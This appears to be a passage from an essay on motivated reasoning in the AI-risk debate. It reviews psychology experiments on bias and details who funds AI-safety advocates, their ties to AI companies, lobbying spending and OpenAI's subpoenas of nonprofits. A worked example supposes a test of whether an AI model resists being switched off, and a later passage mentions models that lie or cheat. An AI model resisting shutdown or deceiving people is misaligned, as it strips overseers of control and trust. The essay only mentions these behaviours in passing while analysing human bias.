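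Alexander thinks bias arguments are most valuable when people direct them at themselves, because people know more about their own histories than strangers do and have less reason to invent faults. He suspects, for example, that he dislikes communism partly because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for good communist arguments. Ballantyne is more pessimistic about self-examination, since introspection seldom reveals a bias, but reading the other side's best work does not depend on introspection. It can still fail, though, and Ballantyne cites psychologists who found that trying harder to consider the opposite of a belief often leaves people more convinced of it.

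## Experiments on motivated reasoning and on how people impute it

A critic who accuses a risk advocate of motivated reasoning is making a kind of psychological claim that psychologists have spent decades trying to test. Kunda (1990) reviewed the early work in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, and proposed that each affects which beliefs people call to mind and how they weigh evidence. She found considerable evidence that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can come up with a justification that seems reasonable.

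If so, clear evidence should leave less room for motivated reasoning. This happened in Britain during Partygate, the scandal over gatherings in Downing Street during the Covid lockdowns. A damaging video came out while a national survey was under way, and Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, found that even supporters of the governing party then rated the government's performance lower. The evidence about extinction from AI is far less clear, so Kunda's limit restrains neither side much on that question, though it may restrain both on a narrower one, such as whether a particular model can write working malware.

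### Two readers of one study

One way to look for motivated reasoning is to ask people to judge the quality of a study. Jonathan Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, did this with scientists, who rated research more highly when its results agreed with what they already believed. Someone with no preference about the results could do the same, so these ratings alone don't establish bias.

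In an invented example, a laboratory tests whether a new AI model will try to avoid being switched off, and reports that it won't. Before reading the report, Anna thought it 90% likely that the model would resist, and Ben thought it 10% likely. Both believe that 70% of such studies are sound. A sound study gives the right answer, and an unsound one is right half the time, by chance.

Anna expected a sound study to report "no resistance" only one time in ten, and an unsound one to report it half the time. The result should therefore lower her confidence that the study is sound from 70% to 32%, while Ben's should rise to 81%. To a bystander, Anna calling the study flawed and Ben praising it would look the same as each protecting a favourite opinion, yet both have reasoned correctly. Anna has not ignored the study either, since her estimate of the chance that the model would resist should fall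 from 90% to 61%. Ben's should fall from 10% to 2%. For both of them, the report is about 5.7 times as likely if the model would not resist as if it would.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out in 2019 that people may doubt a climate study because they started with different beliefs about the climate or about whom to trust, rather than because of motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that standard experimental designs often fail to distinguish these explanations. An experimenter who randomly gives some people welcome evidence and others unwelcome evidence also varies how well the evidence fits what they already believe. Harsh scrutiny of unwelcome studies is therefore weak evidence that a risk advocate or a critic is engaged in motivated reasoning, unless one knows what that person believed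 beforehand.

Even knowing that might not be enough, because Anna could have reached her 90% through wishful or fearful thinking years ago and reasoned correctly since. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that if motives affect only a person's starting belief, almost no experiment can detect the bias, since she will respond to new information as an unmotivated person with the same belief would. They find this kind of bias less troubling in the long run, because the beliefs of people with different motives will converge as information accumulates. This is less reassuring about extinction than about most subjects, since nobody will ever observe many cases.

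### Thaler's test

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler got around part of the problem by sending people messages from which they should learn nothing. He first asked them factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. Thaler assumed that Republicans would like the answer to be high and Democrats would like it to be low.

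1. The subject gives her median guess, a number that she thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose she says 50.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random without telling her which. True News always tells the truth, and Fake News never does. The source tells her either that the answer is greater than 50 or that it is less than 50.
3. She states the probability, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, that the message came from True News. The more accurate her answers, the better her chance of a $10 bonus.

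Suppose the message is "greater than 50". True News would send it if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50. She has said these are equally likely, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her view of the source, however strong or strange her beliefs about crime are. The same is true of "less than 50". If she trusts one message more than the other, her prior belief can't explain it.

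Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, complains that most theories of motivated reasoning exist only in words, but Thaler's has a formula:

odds that the source is truthful, after the message = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is 1 for someone who follows the laws of probability. A motivated reasoner acts as if he had received an extra piece of evidence for whatever he prefers. Since the likelihood ratio in this experiment is 1, any difference between the subject's responses to the two messages must come from the motive factor or from a mistake about the task.

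Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on the paid-task website Mechanical Turk. Of the 1,300 Americans who finished, 987 passed his checks for attention and comprehension, and 897 of those preferred one party to the other. They gave 7,902 assessments on nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. On average, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect appeared clearly on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, lay between trust in the messages that suited people's party and trust in those that didn't. People were also more inclined to believe that they had outperformed others in the experiment.

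A bias of 9 points is real but modest. Subjects gave messages an average 57% chance of being true, which implies roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. Making a message welcome rather than unwelcome therefore had about the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.45. In the earlier worked example, a disinterested expert's warning had a ratio of 4. If motives had no more influence than this on opinions about AI, good evidence would easily overcome them. However, a small bias repeated over hundreds of news items could add up, and a career is worth much more than a $10 bonus.

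Thaler checked several other explanations. Subjects might have wanted to show support for their party rather than say what they believed. But that would already have shaped their first guess, and the half who gave a second guess after reading the message were still more likely to move it in their party's direction. Some subjects may have misunderstood what a median is, but the results were similar among those whose stated ranges were symmetrical. Thaler could not fully rule out that the second screen made people think harder about the question and that harder thinking favoured their party.

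A year later he repeated the experiment with 982 partisans and hypotheses he had registered in advance. The effect reappeared but was smaller, at 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on the other political questions, some of them new. The crime, gender and media questions individually no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The evidence that people moved their second guesses towards their party was also weaker.

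### Taking a side

Thaler's messages don't resemble what people read in newspapers. Little and Nunnari wanted a test that used ordinary political information, so they relied on a different rule of correct reasoning: the order in which someone learns two facts should not affect her final belief. If her motives distort how she reads evidence, order can matter, because a motive can only affect evidence she reads after she has the motive.

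In their first study, Little and Nunnari asked 1,500 Americans about six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show a participant either two politicians from her own party who supported it and two from the other party who opposed it, or the reverse. Each participant also read a reason for or against the proposition, either before or after seeing the politicians. Endorsement by a participant's own party raised her support by about 12 points, twice as much as reading a favourable reason rather than an unfavourable one. A voter may sensibly treat the opinion of politicians she trusts as information, so this effect isn't necessarily blind loyalty. If loyalty had distorted how participants read the reasons, the endorsement should have had a larger effect when it came first. The estimated difference was instead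 slightly negative, and the data largely ruled out a positive difference of even one point.

The second study had another 1,500 participants and no party endorsements. Participants wrote an argument for or against each of three propositions, with their side assigned at random and a bonus for persuasiveness. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, others only afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued for a proposition ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points. In an analysis they had not planned in detail, Little and Nunnari found that about half of the extra gap appeared while participants were reading, which suggests that participants gave more weight to information that helped their case. The memory tests showed no clear effect.

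Linda Babcock and colleagues had found something similar in 1995, when they asked pairs of people to negotiate a mock lawsuit. 28% of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the file failed to settle, compared with only 6% of those who learned them afterwards.

Little and Nunnari's null result on parties and Thaler's apparently conflicting finding both fit the view that party loyalty distorts judgement somewhat on heated questions and hardly at all on dull ones. Thaler asked about subjects such as guns and refugees, on which partisans already cared about the answer, and his messages contained no real information that could outweigh what they wanted to believe. Little and Nunnari used ballot propositions obscure enough for either party to have backed them, and the reasons in their study had real content. Extinction from AI is a heated question for the people who argue about it, though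 it may not be for most voters.

Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend their days arguing. If so, we would expect it both in a researcher who campaigns for a pause in AI development and in a columnist who has written twenty articles calling her a fraud. But the participants in the experiment were ordinary Americans who got their side by coin toss, whereas most campaigners chose their side because they already found it convincing. Someone who studied the evidence before taking a public position resembles the participants who learned their side after reading, at least for the evidence she had read by then.

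High intelligence does not seem to make political bias worse. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's final beliefs with those an unbiased reasoner would have reached. They also gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which people do better if they check answers that seem obvious but are wrong. People with higher scores ended up closer to the unbiased reasoner's beliefs. This is evidence against the common suspicion that clever risk advocates are merely better at talking themselves into things, though it doesn't show whether the same holds for clever people with a financial stake.

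### A version for risk advocates and critics

Thaler invites other researchers to use his design with any factual question that has a numerical answer. An experimenter could recruit people who signed the 2023 extinction statement and people who have publicly rejected such warnings. She might ask both groups what percentage of a set of hacking tasks the best public AI model will complete next June, or how many AI companies will have postponed a release over safety by the end of the year. She should also include neutral questions, such as how much rain will fall in Oslo.

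Nobody can send a message that is certain to be true or certain to be false about a result that doesn't exist yet. The experimenter could collect first guesses now and wait until the testers had next June's result but had not published it. She would then have to ask people for their medians again, because a message based on last year's median may be informative to someone who has since changed their mind. Then she would send the message, ask how likely it was to be true, and reveal the answer a few days later so that everyone could see the scoring.

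She would not have to decide beforehand what each camp wants to hear, because the message people trust more shows which way their motives bias them. Risk advocates might prefer alarming results, which would vindicate them, or reassuring ones, because they would like their children to live. It was similarly unclear which way owning shares would bias the executive. If risk advocates trusted alarming messages by 9 points more and critics trusted reassuring ones by 9 points more, the two camps would be about as biased as Thaler's partisans.

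If the experts' answers in this experiment varied as much as those of Thaler's subjects, about 30 people answering ten questions each would measure a camp's average bias with a standard error of 3 points, enough to detect a bias of 9 points. Showing that one camp was 4 points more biased than the other would take about 140 people in each. An estimate from one person's ten answers would have a standard error of about 17 points, so the test could not show whether any particular executive or critic was biased.

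Such a test would also miss any bias already in people's starting beliefs, which may be where most of it is, and it could not distinguish money from friendship or pride as a motive. Comparing advocates who own shares with advocates who don't would help a little, but those groups differ in other ways too. Many people on both sides also know enough probability theory to spot the trick and answer 50% every time. That would show that they can do the calculation, but not that they read the news without bias. Little and Nunnari's method might work better for such people. The experimenter could randomly assign them to write a brief for or against an obscure AI proposal, and vary whether they learn their side before or after reading the evidence.

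Neither experiment would reveal how dangerous AI is, since the more biased camp could still be right.

### Who sees bias, and where

Psychologists have also studied how people judge bias in others, as those who make the bias charge do. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) described several common biases to Stanford students and asked how prone they and the average American were to each. The students thought they were less prone than the average American, and travellers at San Francisco's airport gave similar answers.

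In another of their studies, students rated themselves against their peers on various good and bad qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that most people overrate themselves in this way and asked whether their own ratings were accurate. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 24% said they had been too generous to themselves, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest. Some must have been right, since some people really are better than average, but most had dismissed a bias that they could hardly have ruled out by introspection.

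Later researchers have confirmed the basic finding that people rate themselves as less biased than others. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated it in 2021 when they repeated two of the original studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 people. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found that more than 85% of over 600 American adults thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one thought they were more biased.

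Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007), in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, attributed the blind spot to people judging others by their behavior but themselves by their thoughts and intentions. When people look inward and find no wish to be unfair, they conclude that they are fair. Introspection is a poor test of bias if, as Kunda proposed, motives affect which memories and methods a person uses, because the person notices the reasons that come to mind but not the reasons that don't. In one experiment, students who had first read an article about the limits of introspection no longer rated themselves as less biased than their peers.

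People sometimes know that they are biased and don't mind. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people who favour a belief for moral reasons are largely aware that they are not being objective. A risk advocate may feel it is right to lean towards alarm when billions of lives are at stake, and a critic may feel it is right to lean towards the people whom today's AI already harms. Each might admit this if asked, so asking an opponent directly is more worthwhile than the research on the bias blind spot would suggest.

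The blind spot supports Ballantyne's objection to people who clear themselves of bias, whichever side they are on. It gives no reason to think that critics are wrong about risk advocates, because people might see others accurately and be mistaken only about themselves.

### How much people expect self-interest to explain

Other experiments compared how much people think self-interest affects others with how much it does. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998), in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, asked students whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15. A little over 60% said they would do it for nothing, and a little over 70% said they would do it for the money. The students guessed that about a third of their peers would agree to do it for nothing and about 60% would for the money. So they expected payment to make nearly three times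 as much difference as it did.

Miller and Ratner found the same pattern for opinions. Students overestimated how much men and women would differ over whether a health plan should cover abortion, and how much smokers and non-smokers would differ over smoking restrictions. In 2021, Cameron Brick and colleagues repeated the blood and smoking studies with preregistered hypotheses and found effects about as large as the originals.

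The blood study has a weakness that repeating it doesn't remove. The students only said what they would do, and people flatter themselves. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students before a charity daffodil sale whether they would buy at least one. 83% said they would, and they expected 56% of their peers to do so, but only 43% bought one. Their cynical view of their peers was much more accurate than their view of themselves. If many of the students who told Miller and Ratner they would give blood without payment would not have turned up, payment may have had more effect than the answers suggest.

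This objection is weaker against the studies of opinions, which aim to measure what people say and are closer to the bias charge. A critic who learns that a researcher has a grant from an effective altruist donor is estimating how much a stake changes an opinion, and the experiments suggest that he will probably guess too high. In the earlier worked example, the weight of an interested expert's warning depended on how often his stake would lead him to raise a false alarm. Miller and Ratner's work is a reason to look for evidence before assuming that it often would. But smokers did differ from non-smokers over smoking, and nobody has shown that a large block of shares in an AI company has as little influence as a student's interest in a health plan.

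People can also be right that someone's judgement is skewed and wrong about why. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, asked married people how much responsibility they and their spouse each had for good things in the marriage, such as settling arguments, and for bad things, such as starting them. The participants also predicted their spouse's answers, and expected the spouse to claim too much credit and accept too little blame. In fact, spouses tended to claim too much responsibility for both. The more likely explanation is that people remember their own actions better than someone else's, because vanity can't explain why they would exaggerate their part in starting arguments.

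An AI safety researcher who spends every day collecting examples of models that lie or cheat might overestimate the danger because those examples come easily to her mind, as a husband's own contributions come to his. Her critics would be right to suspect an error, but greed would not be the cause, and she would still make it if she lost her grant. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to draft harmless emails might underestimate the danger for the same reason.

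Glenn Reeder and colleagues (2005), in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, asked people about the Iraq war, abortion and gay marriage. Respondents attributed worse motives, including more selfish ones, to people who disagreed with them than to people who agreed, especially when the respondents felt strongly about the issue.

Here too, the correct conclusion depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone with good grounds for thinking the war was plainly a mistake has some reason to look for a discreditable explanation for others' support, just as Anna had some reason to doubt the study. So Reeder's results don't prove that the accusers were irrational, but they fit the earlier point that a bystander learns little when opponents accuse each other. An accusation is more informative when the accuser shares the opinion of the accused. If a researcher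 who fears AI says that a fellow risk advocate exaggerates for money, her suspicion can't come from disagreement about the danger.

### From students to experts

Most of these results come from students and online survey respondents. AI experts could be more biased than these participants, since they have salaries, reputations and friendships at stake and many of them argue in public. They could also be less biased, since they know more and colleagues may catch their mistakes.

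Professionals have the blind spot too. In *Of Principles and Pens*, Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001) asked trainee doctors about gifts and visits from drug companies. 61% said that this contact did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other doctors were equally unaffected. Koehler's subjects, who rated studies more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs, were scientists, though for the reasons already given they could have been reasoning correctly.

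The best evidence that training can protect judgement comes from law. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave problems about how to read a statute to about 250 sitting judges, as well as lawyers, law students and members of the public. The researchers varied details that would appeal to people with different political values. Members of the public split according to their values, but the judges largely agreed with one another whatever theirs were. The judges' training protected them on the kind of question they decide every week, but they divided along the same lines as everybody else when asked how dangerous climate change or legal marijuana was.

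By analogy, an AI researcher might judge fairly reliably whether a test of a model was run properly, because she does such work often and colleagues check it. Nobody gets regular practice at estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and no result corrects a bad estimate. There is therefore less reason to expect expertise to prevent motivated reasoning on that question, whether in a safety researcher who puts the figure at 10% or a computer science professor who puts it near zero.

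## Records of who pays the risk advocates

Participants in Thaler's experiment could win $10, whereas people who work on existential risk often depend on donors for their salaries, and sometimes for the survival of their organisation. Much of this money is easy to trace because funders and recipients publish the amounts.

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to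 Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a smaller grant platform compiles, covers thirteen funders. Many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Mainly Tuna's and Moskovitz's money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
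| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to major donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Over a dozen donors; refuses money from major AI companies and their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 from Moskovitz |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Various |

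On these figures, Coefficient gave about 72% of the total in 2025 and will give about 54% in 2026. Coefficient's own figure for 2025, which covers a narrower range of work than Manifund's, would put its share at about 69%. These are shares of what thirteen grantmakers give, so they leave out the money that AI companies spend on their own safety staff, governments on testing institutes and universities on professors. The table also counts some money twice, because some of these funders give to one another.

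Some of the thirteen funders share donors. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year, Tallinn is providing $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. A researcher with grants from three of these bodies may therefore depend on only two donors.

Readers can check funders' figures against recipients' own pages. Coefficient says it is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch AI, which lists every donation of $70,000 or more, records $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, a third of that sum. Some company money also reaches researchers indirectly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the research group's principal supporters, including Coefficient and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

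### Ties between grantmakers and AI companies

Open Philanthropy disclosed the best-known family tie in 2017. Its page about a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, stated that Holden Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The relationship is a clear conflict of interest, but it had been on the public record for nine years when The American Conservative wrote about it in 2026.

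When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. The other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Schmidt's foundation is one of the seven smaller funders in the table. So at least four of the thirteen funders, or the people behind them, invested in Anthropic in its first year.

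Coefficient has tried to limit one such conflict. According to Manifund, it announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, would by default keep no shares in the AI companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their grants for AI policy stay independent of any financial interest in the companies the policy would affect. As Manifund describes it, the rule covers the two organisations' investments but not the personal holdings of their donors and staff.

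Risk advocates' financial dependence on AI companies will probably grow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned share sales could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two likely main channels for the money. The Next Web objects that money from founders' shares, employees' shares and company budgets all comes from the same few companies.

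These ties, like an executive's shares, do not obviously favour alarm. A research group that hopes for money from Anthropic's shareholders has reason to go easy on the company, or to prefer rules the company can accept. The ties are therefore better evidence that risk advocates are too friendly to Anthropic than that they exaggerate the danger.

### Lobbying, videos and policy fellows

Anthropic also pays for political campaigning directly. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported a second $20 million donation in July. At the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, of which only the first $20 million came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The second donation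 brought Anthropic's share to about two-fifths, unless others gave large sums in the three weeks between.

Anthropic says the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (NDTV, *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*). But Public First Action has ties to three committees that support candidates, and a donation reserved for education can free other money for elections. Amodei has also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Several employees together gave another $2.15 million in one quarter (Hindustan Times, *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*).

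PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) relays the familiar dispute over whether Anthropic wants regulation out of real concern or to hinder its competitors. The payments hardly help to settle it, because a company might spend $40 million on lobbying for either reason. (A rival group, Leading the Future, spends heavily against strict rules.)

Other risk advocates pay to reach a wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also funds people who make videos about it. Sponsors can choose presenters who already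 agree with them.

The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, has a less visible connection to Humans First, a group that protests against data centres and calls itself a conservative social movement. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* (2026) traces the group to January 2026, when two people from the Center incorporated the organisation that became Humans First. The plan then was to have both a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Humans First, said the Center had incubated the group and lent it start-up money, to be repaid from donations. It also reports the Center's denial that effective altruists had influenced it to seed the group secretly with conservative activists. The Center added that the less influence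 effective altruism has on AI safety, the better.

Partisan outlets have gone further. Townhall (2026) calls the conservative label "a lie" and says a left-wing network is behind Humans First. Its evidence is largely that members of the Illinois Green Party took part in protests near Chicago, which doesn't show who founded or runs a national group. There is much better evidence for the loan and the incorporation. They are reason enough not to count the Center and Humans First as two independent voices, but they aren't evidence that the protesters are insincere.

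Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows at what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people to work on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon denied steering its fellows' views. Politico later found that large technology companies were funding AI fellows in Congress through a different scientific organisation. A job in a senator's office gives someone a chance to influence policy. To find out whether Open Philanthropy's money changed the advice senators received, someone would have to compare what Horizon's fellows and other aides recommended on the same bills.

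### What sponsorship does in medicine

Medical researchers have made comparisons of this kind for decades. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a typical study, which collects trials of one class of drug, separates the industry-funded ones from the rest, and compares the outcomes. This works because most reports state who paid for the trial and trials within one area are often similar enough to combine.

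A 2017 systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the Cochrane Collaboration pooled 75 of these comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results for a treatment's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Yet the sponsored trials did no worse on the standard checks of quality, and did better on blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who gets which treatment). The bias probably enters elsewhere, for example when a company tests its drug against a weak competitor.

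Forecasts of extinction resemble economic models more than drug trials, since the forecaster has to choose assumptions about the future. Sponsorship seems to matter in economic models too. The review *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* examined models of whether statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, are worth their price. Every study sponsored by a drug company found the statin good value.

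The funding effect doesn't always appear in the data. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal experiments, independent researchers measured larger benefits from statins than industry-sponsored researchers did. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 studies without industry funding, though a difference that size could be chance. If AI research works similarly, a reader should be more suspicious of a funded paper's conclusions than of its measurements.

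In the worked example, the disinterested expert gave 260 warnings in 1,000 cases, and 80 of them were correct. Suppose that a grant had an effect the size of the Cochrane one, leading him to warn 1.34 times as often, and that all the extra warnings were mistaken. He would then give about 348 warnings, with 80 still correct, so each would raise a reader's estimate from 10% to 23% rather than 31%. A sponsorship effect like the one in medicine would be a reason to discount funded warnings somewhat, but not to ignore them.

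The effect might not be the same size. A drug company profits when a trial succeeds, but Moskovitz does not profit in that way if extinction turns out to be likely. If it turns out to be very unlikely, he can spend the money on malaria instead, but many of the people he funds would have to find other work. Their stake is growing, since Coefficient now encourages grantees to ask for larger budgets and pay higher salaries.

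### Tests that nobody seems to have run

To test whether funding changes researchers' views, an investigator could ask everyone who applies for a grant to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century, and ask again two years later. If both groups started at an average of 10%, and the funded applicants rose to 14% and the unfunded to 13%, the grants would explain at most about one point of the four-point increase. Without data from the unfunded applicants, a critic might attribute all four points to the money, when most of the increase came from something that affected everyone, such as a new AI model.

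Successful applicants differ from unsuccessful ones in ways other than funding, so the fairest comparison is between people who narrowly won a grant and people who narrowly missed one. Manifund describes a 2026 funding round that includes suitable cases. Of the 581 projects that applied, reviewers endorsed 91 and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. But the average grant was only about $30,000, so even a careful study of that round would reveal little about the influence of a $68 million grant.

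A test could also use the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and his Future Fund had promised well over $100 million in less than a year. The money stopped because of fraud at the exchange, not because of anything the recipients had said about AI. If grants had been sustaining the recipients' worry about AI, those who lost FTX money should afterwards have become less worried than similar people with other funders.

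The timing makes this hard to measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and many people changed their minds about AI whether or not they had lost a grant. Other donors with similar beliefs also stepped in. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers said the Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from the exchange's charity in 2022. The Center published its extinction statement six months after losing that donor, but this is weaker evidence of conviction than it would otherwise be, because Open Philanthropy had granted the Center about $5 million in the month FTX collapsed. The Center therefore never had to manage without a funder who feared AI.

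Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons, so critics tend to infer bias from the funder's name alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers about the technology's future, conducted by AI Impacts, a research group that had received money from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist sources. Some AI researchers suggested that the funders' beliefs had shaped the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific society for AI, objected more specifically that some questions told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Anyone can check that objection against the wording of the questions, and its merit doesn't depend on who funded the survey. Katja Grace, the survey's co-lead author, replied to the suspicion of bias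 by mentioning an article she had written on the arguments against expecting extinction.

### Donors who fund people who already agree

Even if funded researchers give much higher risk estimates than unfunded ones, the reason could be that donors choose people who already share their beliefs. In that case a researcher's estimate would have been high when she applied, and the grant would have made little difference to it.

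There is plenty of evidence that selection occurs. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than open applications. Project Tailwind, its scheme for founding new AI safety organisations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Tallinn publishes a list of what he wants to support, including speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Few people make these choices. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

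A funder can choose a topic without choosing the conclusion, and a cancer charity does nothing wrong by paying only for cancer research. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and both first prizes went to essays that gave reasons for less alarm. One argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's aims to diverge suddenly from what its makers intended. This is good evidence that the staff were willing to reward critics, although the prizes were tiny compared with the grants.

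If selection explains most of the agreement, the number of worried researchers is a poor measure of how convincing the case for danger is. If donors had instead spent a billion dollars on people who think the danger is small, there would be many more papers defending that view.

### The search for a secret paymaster

Some critics think the payments are part of a hidden plan. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks had blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and others. The sum is believable, since Coefficient alone now expects to commit that much in one year. But Coefficient publishes many of its grants and states their purpose. To show that there was a plot, Sacks would need evidence of concealed payments or instructions, not just of a large budget.

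Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) examined a similar accusation, that China funds opponents of data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, published a report alleging coordination between Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists. The report offered little direct evidence, several of the groups it named denied any Chinese funding, and independent researchers who looked for a coordinated Chinese effort found very little.

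Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its plan to change from a nonprofit structure to one more like an ordinary company. Several nonprofits opposed the same plan, and OpenAI used the courts to investigate whether Musk was behind them. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the company had subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation; the Midas Project, a small watchdog group; and the Future of Life Institute.

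Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's demand to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin said that Musk had no part in Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while California was debating an AI safety law that Encode supported. Encode objected to the subpoena and refused to hand over the documents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, also denied that Musk funded his group.

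Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said it was reasonable to ask who paid for Encode's work because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. The brief is a fair reason to ask about Encode's funding, but a weak reason to demand its messages about a state law. Joshua Achiam, who led work on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

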